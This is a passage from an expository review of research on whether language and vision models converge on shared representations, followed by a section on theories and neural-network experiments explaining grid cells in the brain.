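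Width is the number of units in a layer. Suppose each of n items gets a random vector of d numbers in model A and an unrelated random vector of d numbers in model B. CKA in effect correlates each of A's units with each of B's. The true correlations are all zero, but in a finite sample each one comes out slightly above or below zero, and CKA squares them before adding them up, so the errors can't cancel. With d² pairs of units and an average squared error of 1/(n − 1), the total is d²/(n − 1). Comparing each model with itself in the same way gives about d + d²/n, so the chance score is roughly

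(d/n) / (1 + d/n)

With 1,024 items, two random models would score about 0.5 if they had 1,024 units each and 0.8 if they had 4,096. Real networks have lower chance scores because a few directions carry most of the variation in their activity, but these scores still rise with width. The chance level of mutual kNN is k/(n − 1), regardless of width.

Depth matters because researchers usually report the score of the best-matching pair of layers. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 possible pairs, and two with 48 layers each have 2,304. Comparing more pairs raises the highest score even when nothing matches. Gröger and colleagues show that this inflation grows slowly, at most as fast as the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs. But deep models are usually wide as well, so the inflation from depth adds to the inflation from width.

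They correct for this by measuring chance directly. They shuffle the captions among the images, using the same shuffle for every layer, and repeat the whole analysis, including the choice of the best pair of layers. Many shuffles give a range of scores for mismatched data. If t is the 95th percentile of these scores, any score up to t becomes 0 and a higher score s becomes (s − t)/(1 − t). For instance, if t is 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2.

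Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of language and vision models, using the same 1,024 captioned images and the same model families as Huh and colleagues. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which measures how far apart two sets of points remain after the best rotation, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For mutual kNN, it stayed near 0.85. Comparisons between language and video models showed the same pattern.

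Gröger and colleagues concluded that models are converging on which items are neighbours, but not on overall geometry. A version of CKA that responds only to short distances showed no alignment after calibration, so the models seem to place the same items near each other, but at different distances. The researchers call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Aristotle's interest in relations between things, or, as Brbić puts it, "who is near whom". It is weaker than the platonic hypothesis, because models with the same geometry must have the same neighbours, but the reverse is not true.

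Given a correlation of 0.45, the group's claim that the global trend largely disappears is a little strong. The correlations also measure only whether alignment rises with capability. Two models could be well aligned at every level of capability and show no trend. According to EPFL, the group contacted the researchers who proposed the original hypothesis before publishing, and Brbić found their response very constructive.

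### Fifteen million possible neighbours

A sample of 1,024 pictures contains few close neighbours for any given picture. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) used the same pictures as queries but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. Alexei Efros, who made the point about museum catalogues, co-wrote the paper.

The mutual kNN score between DINOv2 and a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model, with k = 10, was 0.135 in the original collection and 0.008 in a collection of 15 million captioned images. With k = 1, the score fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

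Koepke and colleagues illustrate the reason with a picture of a car. In a small collection, both models may have the same nearest neighbour because nothing closer is available. In a large one, their nearest neighbours may both be sensible but come from different pictures. The vision model's may be another car photographed from the same angle, while the language model's may be a caption that names the same make of car.

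Two models are less likely to agree on 10 items out of 15 million than on 10 out of 1,024, so the score would probably have fallen somewhat whatever the models had learned. The important comparison is with pairs of models of the same kind, such as two sizes of OpenLLaMA, or DINOv2 and the image half of CLIP, which still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. The score of 0.008 is still far above chance, which is less than one in a million at that size. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, and that the few matches left in the large collections were mostly near-duplicate pictures that their filter had missed.

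When k grew with the collection, staying at 1% of the items, the score hardly changed. Likewise, in a collection of a million items, better language models no longer aligned better with vision models at k = 10, but they did when k was 1% of the collection.

They also tested whether the 2024 trend had continued. Using the original 1,024 pictures, they tested 55 language models, fitted a line to those that Huh and colleagues had used, and extended it to newer, stronger models. They judged the fit by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and negative when the line does worse than guessing the average. With capability measured by four tests of reasoning and knowledge, R² for the newer models ranged from −1.75 to −0.58, because alignment had levelled off. Leaving out models with extra training in following instructions or reasoning didn't improve the fit. But the trend partly continued on two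 measures closer to next-word prediction, with R² of 0.30 and 0.49. These two measures arguably test the hypothesis more fairly, since it holds that next-word prediction produces the convergence, though the newest models score close to the maximum on them. The study also used a single fixed vision model. Larger versions of that model, DINOv2, gave the same plateau, but nobody has yet tested what happens when language and vision models improve together.

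To find out what the models do share, Koepke and colleagues used photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into categories, and captions of up to 500 words written by Google's Gemini. They compared the agreement between language and vision models with the agreement between good vision models, which they treated as a ceiling. Language and vision models reached 83–92% of the ceiling on CKA but only 51–58% on RSA. RSA was 0.75 when they kept only the three strongest directions of variation in each model, and fell to 0.55 as they added the weaker ones. Those three directions account for about 80% of the CKA score, so a high CKA may reflect only the broad layout of the representations. Agreement rose with caption length up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words, then levelled off.

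Koepke and colleagues take this to mean that the models represent the same kinds of things but arrange the details differently. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word *Umwelt* for the world as an animal perceives it, such as the heat gradients a tick senses or the echoes a bat hears. Koepke and colleagues suggest that vision and language models have overlapping Umwelten instead of one shared picture of reality.

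One result from the same study fits less well with the claim that language and vision models differ on details. Within single categories, where only fine differences remain, RSA between the two kinds of model reached 77–85% of the ceiling, well above the figure for all pairs of images. So they share a good deal of the order inside a category. The evidence for a split over details comes mainly from the neighbour lists and the test with the weaker directions.

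### What counts as local

Koepke and colleagues dispute Gröger and colleagues' conclusion about local agreement. Gröger and colleagues call mutual kNN local because it depends only on an item's nearest neighbours. Koepke and colleagues object that 10 neighbours out of 1,024 is 1% of the collection, which would be 150,000 pictures in a collection of 15 million. In their view, the "local" agreement that remained after calibration and the "global" agreement that didn't are both aspects of the same coarse overlap.

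The experiments don't conflict. Calibration tests whether agreement exceeds chance, and enlarging the collection tests how fine the agreement is. The steady score at 1% suggests that the original experiment estimated something real, which is how far two models agree about which 1% of all pictures most resemble a given one. That is a coarse measure to call "local". But if CKA and mutual kNN both measure coarse overlap, it is unclear why calibration should weaken the trend in one and not the other.

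*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates two differences between mutual kNN and CKA. The scores differ in scale and in what they compare. Mutual kNN uses only the identities of the neighbours, while CKA uses numerical similarities. To separate these differences, the paper uses a score that covers the whole collection without comparing distances. The score is based on each model's minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the items with the smallest total length. For 1,024 items, each tree has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common.

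After calibration, this score also rose with model capability. Across the same 204 pairs, its rank correlation with mutual kNN was 0.968. You et al. then made both scores stricter by giving each shared neighbour or link a smaller weight the more the two models disagree about its length. The weight is exp(−|log a − log b|/τ), where a and b are the rescaled lengths in the two models. A smaller τ penalises disagreement more heavily. The table gives the weight of a link that is 10% longer in one model than in the other, and the share of the original score that remained.

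| τ | Weight for a 10% mismatch | Neighbour score remaining | Tree score remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores had to fall, since a smaller τ lowers the weight of every imperfect match. More informatively, the rise with capability also flattened for both scores. You et al. conclude that models converge on which items belong together, at every scale, but much less on the distances between them.

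The claim about distances is convincing and agrees with what Gröger and colleagues found for short distances. The claim about scale is weaker, because much of a minimum spanning tree is local. The tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and in a collection of 1,024 items these links make up at least 512 of the tree's 1,023. Mutual kNN with k = 1 measures the same relations, which may explain much of the correlation of 0.968. All the comparisons between images and captions also used the original 1,024 pictures, so they don't resolve the objection about coarseness.

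### Noise in the captions

A low score may also come from the wording of the captions, which partly determines how a language model represents them. Kutlu corrected for this with the method described earlier when comparing 16 language models with a large version of DINOv2. The comparison used 3,200 photographs with five captions each and 5,000 video clips with 20 captions each.

The models differed widely in how consistently they represented captions of the same scene. On a scale where 1 means that wording makes no difference, they ranged from 0.23 to 0.80 for the photographs and from 0.20 to 0.58 for the clips. Correcting for these differences changed some comparisons. Measured by CKA with single captions, a sentence encoder with only 22 million parameters aligned better with vision than any of the 7-billion-parameter models. It scored 0.268 for the clips, against 0.171 for Pythia-6.9B,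 the best of the large models. After correction, Pythia-6.9B was ahead, 0.546 to 0.516, because the small encoder's lead had come mostly from being less affected by wording.

The trends with model size also changed. In the Pythia family, larger models had lower raw alignment with vision, and nearly all of the decline came from their greater sensitivity to wording. Raw alignment can therefore rise or fall with model size even when agreement about scenes barely changes.

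Mutual kNN has no exact correction of this kind, but averaging the captions has a similar effect. For the photographs, Pythia-6.9B's score rose from 0.118 with one caption to 0.211 with five. For the clips, it rose from 0.038 to 0.154 with 20 captions. Koepke and colleagues found the opposite when they added more captions per image, because they treated each caption as a separate item, so the extra captions crowded the space and changed the lists of neighbours. They acknowledged this as a limitation of the score.

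Noise may also explain part of the fall at 15 million. An odd choice of words shifts a caption's position slightly, which matters little among 1,024 widely spaced items but can change all its neighbours in a dense collection. The comparison with same-kind models doesn't settle the point, because two language models read the same caption and are affected by the same odd wording. For the photographs, Kutlu found that the typical CKA between two language models was 0.574 when both read the same caption and 0.193 when they read different captions of the same picture. Shared inputs could therefore explain part of the stability that Koepke and colleagues found in same-kind pairs. Missing detail can't explain the whole gap, however, since agreement levelled off even with captions of several hundred words.

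The size of the remaining gap depends on the standard of comparison. For the photographs, the corrected alignment of Pythia-6.9B with DINOv2 was 0.672, almost equal to the 0.679 for the best-aligned vision model from another family. For the clips, the two scores were 0.546 and 0.684. Some vision models aligned with DINOv2 at only 0.12 to 0.14, far below any of the large language models, so vision models haven't all converged with one another either. Kutlu's correction passed its test on the clips, where it used two captions to predict the effect of averaging up to 18, with an average error of at most 0.004. It missed the required precision on the photographs, and the planned test for a remaining gap there was inconclusive.

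### Translation without pairs

All these scores start from matched inputs, so the researcher already knows which caption goes with which image. A harder test is to find the matches from geometry alone. If two models had the same map of the four towns, with the names removed, a researcher could lay one map over the other. But the towns form a rectangle, which looks the same after a half-turn, so the researcher couldn't tell Ashby from Denham. An irregular outline would fit in only one way. If the representations of millions of texts form an irregular enough shape, and two models share it, someone could translate between the models without any matched examples.

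Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this for text encoders, models that turn a passage into one vector for uses such as search. Their system, vec2vec, received a million vectors from one encoder and a million from another, computed from different passages. It learned to convert both kinds into a common space, and from there into either encoder's space. They trained it to make converted vectors hard to distinguish from real ones, to recover the original vector after converting it to the other space and back, and to preserve the similarities between passages.

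The researchers then translated the vectors of new passages and searched for the closest true vector among 8,192 candidates. Depending on the pair of encoders, the closest one belonged to the right passage 82% to 100% of the time. Before translation, most pairs of spaces had nothing in common, with cosine similarities near 0. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.)

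Average cosine similarity may be a poor measure of how well individual items match, because the vectors in an encoder's embedding space can all point in roughly the same direction. Jha and colleagues therefore also counted correct matches. For one pair of encoders, a standard matching method they used for comparison reached a cosine similarity of 0.85, almost as high as vec2vec's 0.87, but it identified practically none of the passages, while vec2vec identified 95%.

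Successful translation is stronger evidence than a neighbour score because the shared shape must be detailed enough to identify individual passages. It also means that someone who steals a database of vectors could recover information about the original documents without access to the encoder that produced the vectors.

The result is narrower than the platonic hypothesis. Jha and colleagues limit their claim to networks trained with the same objective on the same kind of data, and three of their main encoders were built on the same earlier language model, BERT. They trained vec2vec on questions and Wikipedia passages, and its accuracy on medical records ranged from 100% for one pair of encoders to 1% for another. Training was also unstable, so they ran it several times and kept the best attempt. Text encoders share a fine-grained geometry at least for ordinary prose, but that doesn't help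 decide between Huh and colleagues and Koepke and colleagues, who disagree about language and vision.

### Similarity, function and error

Model stitching, which tests whether one network can use another's representations, can give a different result from a similarity score. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied both to the same world models, which predict what will happen next in an environment after a given action. They trained the models on five simulated tasks, such as steering through a maze and pushing an object. Each model received its images through a different ready-made vision network, which stayed fixed, but the part that made the predictions had the same design in every model.

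During training, mutual kNN between the predicting parts generally rose when the vision networks were transformers, the architecture that most language models also use. With ResNet, an older design, it stayed low. Similarity mostly dropped when training began and recovered later, so the rise wasn't simply carried over from the vision networks. But similarity didn't keep rising with longer training.

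The researchers then used a small trained adapter to join the first three layers of one world model to the last three of another, and used the result to plan actions. In the maze, the combinations succeeded in 72% to 90% of trials. In a task that required getting around a wall, success depended on the order of the models. When the first layers came from the DINOv2 model and the last from a model based on a vision network called MAE, the success rate was 42%. In the reverse order it was 2%. Joining the MAE model's first layers to the last layers of a third model gave 0%, although the intact MAE model succeeded in more than half of its trials. Mutual kNN gives the same score in either order, so it could not have predicted this difference. Li and colleagues suggest that the MAE model's early layers lacked information that the other models' later layers needed, and that no adapter could supply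 it.

Models can have very similar representations and still perform poorly. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some took chemical formulas written as text, and others took the positions of atoms. On materials like those in their training data, the models that predicted energy more accurately had representations closer to the best model's, while the weak models' representations differed from one another. Huh and colleagues had reported the same pattern for vision. On unfamiliar molecules, nearly all the models' representations contained little information, and by global measures they were more similar than on the familiar materials. For example, models that represented only a molecule's size would agree almost perfectly but be useless to a chemist.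 The researchers plotted the errors of one model, which were larger on the unfamiliar molecules than on the familiar materials.

A high similarity score is evidence that models are converging on reality only if the models also perform well on the same inputs and the score stays high after calibration for chance. Even then, we can't tell from the score where the similarity came from. Edamadaka and colleagues found that training data shaped the representations more than architecture did. A model trained on small molecules differed from nearly all the models trained on materials, including one with almost the same design. Language and vision models have learned from much of the same internet, where people chose what to photograph and wrote the captions. Koepke and colleagues say that we should expect broad agreement about categories from such overlapping data anyway.

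## What task produces a grid code: the derivations

Task constraints can explain why two systems agree, which similarity scores can't do. Neuroscientists have tried many times to derive the grid code from such constraints, so grid cells help show how much of a neural code the world determines and how much depends on the task and the available cells.

### Four facts to explain

*If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) lists four facts that a theory of grid cells should explain.

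1. Each grid cell fires at locations that form a hexagonal lattice.
2. Grid cells come in modules. The cells of one module share a lattice and differ only by a shift of it, and together the shifts cover the whole space.
3. A rodent has a handful of modules, each with its own lattice.
4. Other cells fire on the same lattice as a module, but only when the animal is heading in a particular direction.

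Most researchers believe that grid cells serve path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements, as a person does when crossing a dark room.

### Twelve positions, seven cells

A one-dimensional example shows why a repeating code suits this task. Take a circular track with 12 positions, numbered 0 to 11. A place code needs 12 cells, one for each position, but two grid modules can distinguish all 12 with seven cells. In the first module, three cells fire in sequence, so each fires at every third position. In the second, four cells fire in sequence, so each fires at every fourth position.

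| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active cell, period 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Active cell, period 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Position 7 is (1, 3). When the animal steps forward, each module moves to its next cell, or back to 0 if it was at its last. This gives (2, 0), which is position 8. The same rule works everywhere on the track, and neither module needs information from the other. On a longer track, a third module with period 5 would bring the total to 12 cells and 60 positions.

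Seven cells could mark even more positions, since there are 2⁷ = 128 ways of switching them on and off. But if a code assigned these patterns to positions at random, the animal would need a separate rule for updating the pattern at every position, because one cell's activity before a step forward wouldn't determine which cell should be active after it. Grid modules have much of the capacity of this random code, and they can be updated easily, like place cells.

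The grid code is harder to read than a place code. No weighted sum of the seven cells gives the position number, so a linear probe would fail even though the code specifies the position exactly. A decoder has to detect that two particular cells are active together, which is a nonlinear operation. Neighbour scores would be misleading too, because position 0 shares an active cell with positions 3 and 4 but not with position 1. (Real grid cells have broad, overlapping fields, which makes this problem less severe.)

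### Evidence that grid cells serve path integration

Continuous attractor models show how each module can move on to its next cell. Suppose each cell in the period-3 module excites two partners that fire at the same positions as it does, one mainly during forward movement and the other mainly during backward movement. The forward partner of cell 1 excites cell 2, and the backward partner excites cell 0. When the animal runs forward, the forward partners are more active, so activity moves from cell 1 to cell 2. *Accurate Path Integration in Continuous Attractor Network Models of Grid Cells* (Burak and Fiete, 2009) showed that a two-dimensional network of this general kind can produce regular grids from the animal's velocity and heading alone.

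The partners in these models correspond to the real cells that respond to both grid position and heading. Dorrell and Whittington report that connections estimated from spike timing match the shifted wiring the models require. That is good evidence for the mechanism, but it doesn't explain why the grid is hexagonal. *Continuous attractor network models of grid cell firing based on excitatory–inhibitory interactions* points out that such networks can integrate movement without producing a hexagonal grid, which appears only if their connections take a suitable form.

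Lesions provide a second kind of evidence. *Disentangling the Role of the MEC and LEC* (Save and Sargolini, 2017) reviews experiments on rats with damage to the medial entorhinal cortex, where grid cells are found, or to the neighboring lateral entorhinal cortex. Rats with medial damage had trouble returning to their nest after a winding search for food and reproducing a distance on a track without landmarks. Rats with lateral damage could still return to their nest normally. But the rats that had trouble returning were also worse at using distant landmarks to find a hidden platform, and the medial region contains other spatial cells, so lesions can't isolate what grid cells do.

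Gill, Ancau and colleagues (2017), in *Impaired path integration in mice with disrupted grid cell firing*, disrupted grid cells more selectively by removing NMDA receptors, which respond to the signalling chemical glutamate, from the region behind the hippocampus. This spared the other spatial cells they recorded there and in the hippocampus. Medical Xpress' *Impaired path integration in mice with disrupted grid cell firing* (2017) describes the behavioural test. Mice first swam to a platform through a straight or L-shaped corridor. The researchers then removed the corridor, and the mice had to find the platform again in the dark, with noise masking sounds. The more a mouse's grid cells were disrupted, the further its route strayed from the best one. With the lights on and a flag on the platform, all the mice did about equally well, so the affected mice could still swim and were motivated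 to reach it.

Chen, Manson and colleagues (2016), in *Absence of Visual Input Results in the Disruption of Grid Cell Firing*, found that darkness badly disrupts the grid pattern in mice, even when the head-direction signal largely survives. This seems to contradict the picture above, because an animal most needs path integration in the dark.

Peng, Throm and colleagues (2025), in *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation*, offer a way to reconcile the findings. They trained 17 mice to leave a home base, find a randomly placed lever, press it and return for food. In this task the usual firing maps lost their grid pattern, in both light and darkness. But pairs of grid cells that had fired together during free foraging still did so (the correlation between the two conditions was 0.89), and a decoder estimated the mouse's direction of movement better than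 chance in all 24 sessions tested. The grid had shifted to line up with the lever, which moved between trials, so averaging over trials blurred it. The grid's orientation also drifted in the dark, and the drift predicted which way the mouse would head home.

The case that grid cells take part in path integration is therefore strong. Hannah Monyer, whose laboratory carried out the deletion study, went further, saying it proves that grid cells perform path integration. Peng and colleagues, who include Monyer, more cautiously leave open whether the integration happens in the grid network or earlier.

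### Encoding position without movement

Many theorists have tried to derive grid cells just from the need to encode position efficiently. The natural version of this problem produces place cells instead. Sengupta and colleagues, whose result Dorrell and Whittington summarise, looked for the non-negative code that maximises the sum, over all pairs of positions, of

(s(x, x′) − α) · g(x)·g(x′)

Here g(x) is the list of firing rates at position x, s(x, x′) is the similarity of two positions, which falls with distance, and α is a threshold. A large inner product is better for nearby pairs, and a small one is better for distant pairs. Firing rates can't be negative, so the smallest possible inner product is zero, which occurs when two positions share no active cells. That favours cells that each fire in one small region. Sengupta and colleagues proved that place cells are optimal with infinitely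 many neurons.

Dordek, Soudry and colleagues (2016), in *Extracting grid cell characteristics from place cell inputs*, obtained hexagonal firing patterns without any signal about the animal's velocity. They simulated an animal wandering an arena covered by 625 place cells, all connected to one output cell. The learning rule adjusted the connections until the output was the first principal component of the input, meaning the weighted sum that varies most as the animal moves. When the weights could be negative, the output cell fired in a square pattern. When the weights had to be non-negative, to match the mostly excitatory connections from the hippocampus, the pattern became hexagonal. Across about 1,500 simulations, this constraint raised the average gridness, a score for how hexagonal a pattern is, from 0.30 to 1.07.

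The explanation starts with symmetry. *The Hippocampal Place Field Gradient* (Zhou and Chen, 2025) proves that if the similarity between the activity at two places depends only on the displacement between them, the eigenvectors of the similarity table are sine and cosine waves. The four towns on a ring road were a small case of this.

The shape of the place fields determines which waves dominate. If each field is a simple bump, the slowest waves dominate. Dordek and colleagues surrounded each bump with a ring of negative activity, so that the whole field summed to zero. A slow wave hardly changes across such a field, so the contributions from the bump and the ring cancel. A very fast wave averages out within the bump. Waves of intermediate frequency survive, as they would in a band-pass filter.

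Waves of one frequency can still run in any direction, and non-negativity favours a hexagonal combination. Two equal waves at right angles form a square pattern that ranges from −2 to 2, so it needs an added constant of 2 to stay non-negative. Three equal waves with directions 60° apart can form a hexagonal pattern that ranges from −1.5 to 3, so a constant of 1.5 is enough. The constant uses up activity without helping to distinguish places, so a smaller one is better. In later work that Dorrell and Whittington review, Sorscher and colleagues developed the same band-pass argument and attributed the hexagons to an interaction within such triplets of waves.

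The main problem with this theory is that its simulations produced hexagons from place fields with a negative surround but not from simple bumps, which fit the recordings better. Dordek and colleagues partly answered this by also obtaining hexagons when they used changes in the place cells' activity over time, or let the output cell adapt to its recent activity.

The more serious problem is that the lattices of different output cells are rotated relative to each other, often by about 30°, while the cells in a real module share one orientation. The model also produced at most two modules, while rats have at least five, as Dordek and colleagues acknowledge. Pettersen and colleagues had the same alignment problem when they required a code to preserve the distances between nearby places. Their cells became hexagonal, but aligned only when they added path integration.

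If encoding is the only goal, alignment is a flaw. On the circular track, each of the three cells in the period-3 module responds the same way at positions 1, 4, 7 and 10, so their activity doesn't distinguish these positions. If the cells had different patterns, each could help separate positions that the others leave ambiguous. A theory that requires only an efficient code will therefore tend to predict cells with varied patterns instead of modules.

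### One rule for every place

Dorrell, Latham and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Neural Representations*, made movement part of the problem. They required that, for every position x and every step Δx,

g(x + Δx) = W(Δx)g(x)

The matrix W(Δx) depends on the step but not on where the animal starts. For the circular track, g(x) is a list of seven zeros and ones, and the matrix for a forward step moves each 1 to the next place within its module. An animal with such matrices for north, south, east and west could go one step north, one east and one south, and work out that a step west leads home, even if it had never taken that route.

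The requirement restricts the code to a sum of waves:

g(x) = a₀ + Σ [a_d sin(k_d·x) + b_d cos(k_d·x)]

The vectors k_d set the frequencies and directions of the waves, and a_d and b_d set how much each neuron uses them. A matrix can shift a wave only if the code contains both its sine and its cosine, so each wave takes up two neurons' worth of capacity. A population of N neurons must have fewer than N/2 waves.

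The requirement that firing rates can't be negative then produces modules. If only a small constant can be added to keep a neuron's rate above zero, the neuron has to combine many waves whose frequencies form a regular lattice, which gives it a repeating firing pattern. The population can't support a different set of waves for each neuron, but neurons can share one set if their patterns are shifted copies of each other, because shifting a pattern doesn't change which waves it uses.

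The hexagons come from the range of useful frequencies. Very slow waves barely change within the area the animal visits, and very fast ones distinguish places too close together to matter. In two dimensions, the useful frequencies form a ring-shaped band, and a hexagonal lattice fits the most points into that band.

To get several modules, Dorrell and colleagues needed a different measure of how well a code separates places. They penalised each pair of places by exp(−‖g(x) − g(x′)‖²/2σ²), where σ is roughly the distance at which two representations become distinguishable. With σ = 1, moving two representations from distance 0 to distance 2 lowers the penalty by 0.86, while moving them from 2 to 4 lowers it by only 0.14. Under this nonlinear objective, the best code therefore concentrates on places that are still easy to confuse. Rewarding squared distance would instead favour pairs that were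 already easy to tell apart, because the first move would gain 4 and the second 12.

The nonlinear objective favours waves that don't repeat together. On a track, modules with periods 3 and 6 would use nine cells to mark only six positions, because both are back at their starting points after six steps. But each neuron can stay non-negative only if its waves do repeat together. Separate modules meet both requirements because frequencies are related within each module and unrelated across modules.

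The theory also predicts that modules are rotated relative to each other by a small angle, usually between 3° and 8°. Dorrell and colleagues found this roughly consistent with published recordings, in what they call a rudimentary analysis. The theory does worse in three dimensions, where it predicts a regular lattice but recordings show irregularly scattered fields. Dorrell and colleagues suggest that the animals navigate suboptimally in three dimensions, but the theory may equally be missing a constraint that matters there.

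### The best code depends on the conditions

Dorrell and Whittington compared the alternatives by changing one requirement at a time, while always keeping firing rates non-negative and limiting total activity. Here, a linear objective is one like that of Sengupta and colleagues, and a nonlinear objective is one like the exponential penalty.

| Conditions | Linear objective | Nonlinear objective |
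|---|---|---|
| Few neurons, no path integration | Place cells | Cells with several scattered fields |
| Few neurons, with path integration | One grid module | Several grid modules |
| More neurons than positions, with or without path integration | Place cells | Place cells |

When neurons are plentiful, place cells are the better code whatever the task. If the animal on the circular track had 12 cells to spare, it could assign one to each position, and each cell could pass activity to its neighbour at every step. A grid code is worthwhile only when there are too few neurons to cover the space with place cells at the required resolution.

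Wei, Prentice and Balasubramanian (2015), in *A principle of economy predicts the functional architecture of grid cells*, also support the link with scarcity. They assumed a series of repeating modules and looked for the arrangement that needs the fewest neurons for a given resolution. They found that the lattice should be triangular, with each module's spacing about 1.4 to 1.7 times that of the next smaller module, which is consistent with measurements in rodents. Because they assumed repeating modules, their result explains the proportions of a grid system but not why it exists.

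The table's entry for several modules has less support than the others. Dorrell and Whittington know of only two theories in which several aligned modules emerge without being built in. Both use the same nonlinear objective, and one is their own earlier work. Neither explains the cells that respond to both position and heading, because a matrix W(Δx) specifies the result of a step but not which neurons carry the velocity signal. No derivation yet accounts for all four facts. Recurrent networks trained on path integration might explain these cells, but researchers dispute what those networks show.

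### Waves from transition statistics

Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman proposed in 2017 that grid cells reflect which places tend to follow which. In their theory, the hippocampus holds a successor representation, a table of how often an animal can expect to visit each place in future, given where it is now. If T contains the probabilities of moving from each place to each other place in one step, the table is

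M = I + γT + γ²T² + … = (I − γT)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix and γ, a number below 1, gives less weight to visits further in the future. M has the same eigenvectors as T. For an animal wandering at random in a square room they are periodic, and with their negative values set to zero some of them look like grid cells.

Dorrell and Whittington call the theory elegant but list several ways it fits the data poorly. Many of the eigenvectors are stripes or shapeless blobs, especially in rooms that aren't square. The theory predicts only two cells for each grid spacing, while a real module has thousands. Clean grids appear only if the animal moves at random, but real grids are much less sensitive to how the animal moves. The theory also doesn't account for the cells that respond to heading.

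On the ring road, the PMI table behind the platonic argument has the same eigenvectors as a successor table for a random walk. Such statistics are enough to produce a map, but not a module of aligned grid cells. That requires a rule for updating the code after each step, non-negative firing and a limited number of neurons.

### What the world leaves open

Place cells and grid cells, which are in neighbouring regions of the same brain, represent the same space differently. In the table's terms, the two codes are good solutions under different conditions. This counts against the idea that a shared world leads every capable system to one representation, but it fits the weaker claim that systems with the same task and the same limits will develop the same one.

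Even then, they may agree on only part of the code. On the circular track, the activity of a single module goes round a ring. In two dimensions it can cycle in two independent directions, which gives it the shape of a doughnut, or torus. Xu and colleagues derived this shape from the demands of navigation, and *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells* (Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues, 2022) found it in recordings. Xu and colleagues also built a network whose activity had to lie on a torus, and varied the torus's size. Hexagonal firing appeared only at intermediate sizes. The firing fields were diffuse on a small torus and closer to squares on a large one.

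These derivations give little reason to expect grid cells in a language model. A model that has learned where towns are from text doesn't have to update its position after every step, and its units can usually take negative values. If its map looks different from a rat's, that doesn't mean it has learned less about where the towns are.

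## Grid codes in trained networks: the experiments and the dispute

Researchers can train a network to track a simulated animal's position and then look at what its units do, instead of working out the best code on paper. They usually choose a recurrent network, in which the units' activity at one moment feeds into their activity at the next. The animal wanders around an arena, often a square about two metres wide. The network receives the animal's velocity at each step, and training adjusts the weights until the output gives the animal's position. The researchers then map each unit's average activity across the arena, as they would for a real cell, and look for hexagonal patterns.

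Most of the dispute is about how much of the hexagonal grid comes from the choice of target, the form in which the network outputs its position. Researchers have to choose a target even if they don't design the network to produce hexagons, so the task may not fully explain the code when hexagons appear.

### From coordinates to place cells

Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, reported the first grid-like units in a network trained to navigate. The network had 100 recurrent units and two outputs, one for each coordinate. Its units were noisy, and training penalised large weights and high activity. After training, some units fired at regularly spaced spots, while others fired in bands across the arena or along one wall. The wall units appeared early in training and the grid units later. In young rats, border cells also mature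 before grid cells, at about two weeks compared with four.

The grid patterns matched the brain less well. They were rectangular in a square arena and closer to triangular in triangular and hexagonal arenas, whereas real grid cells usually fire in a hexagonal pattern even in a square box. The networks' patterns also repeated only a few times. Cueva and Wei noted that laboratory rats have probably lived in enclosures of several shapes, and suggested testing whether rats raised in a single square enclosure develop square grids.

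Banino and colleagues, a team led from DeepMind, published a more elaborate model in *Nature* the same year. They trained it to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells with Gaussian fields, meaning that each cell is most active at one location and less active with distance from it. The model had an extra layer between its recurrent part and its outputs, and training used dropout, which silenced a random half of that layer's units at each step. Roughly hexagonal patterns appeared in that layer. Dorrell and Whittington call these units "somewhat griddy" and report an objection from Sorscher and colleagues that the units are no more grid-like than filtered noise.

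The objection is that high gridness scores can arise by chance. To compute the score, a researcher correlates a unit's firing map with shifted copies of itself, then correlates the resulting map with rotated copies of itself. For a hexagonal lattice, the resulting map looks the same after a rotation of 60° or 120°, but not after 30°, 90° or 150°. The score is the lowest correlation at the first two angles minus the highest at the other three. Blurring random values across an arena produces blobs of similar size and spacing, and in some of these maps six blobs will happen to surround a seventh, which can give a high score. A layer with hundreds of units can contain such maps, so its scores need to be compared with those of blurred noise.

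Li, Deng and Wang (*Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, 2020) found that the patterns in a network like Banino's also depended on details of training. Hexagons appeared only with a low learning rate and a strict limit on the size of each correction, while faster training gave square patterns. Li and colleagues also saw grid-like maps in a network with no memory, which estimated its position from single images, and concluded that grid codes are a general way to represent space. But a network with no memory can't path-integrate, so this result makes path integration a less likely explanation of the patterns.

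In *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019) proposed a theory of when hexagons should appear. In their simulations the target place cells had a negative surround, as in the model where Dordek and colleagues got hexagons without any movement signal. When the units' firing rates couldn't fall below zero, the trained networks developed clear hexagonal grids. Unlike the grids in Dordek's model, these also shared one orientation, so they formed a proper module. The highlights of the group's later paper, *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, state that "RNNs [recurrent networks] trained to path integrate with nonnegative firing develop hexagonal grid cells", but don't mention the surround.

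### Eleven thousand networks

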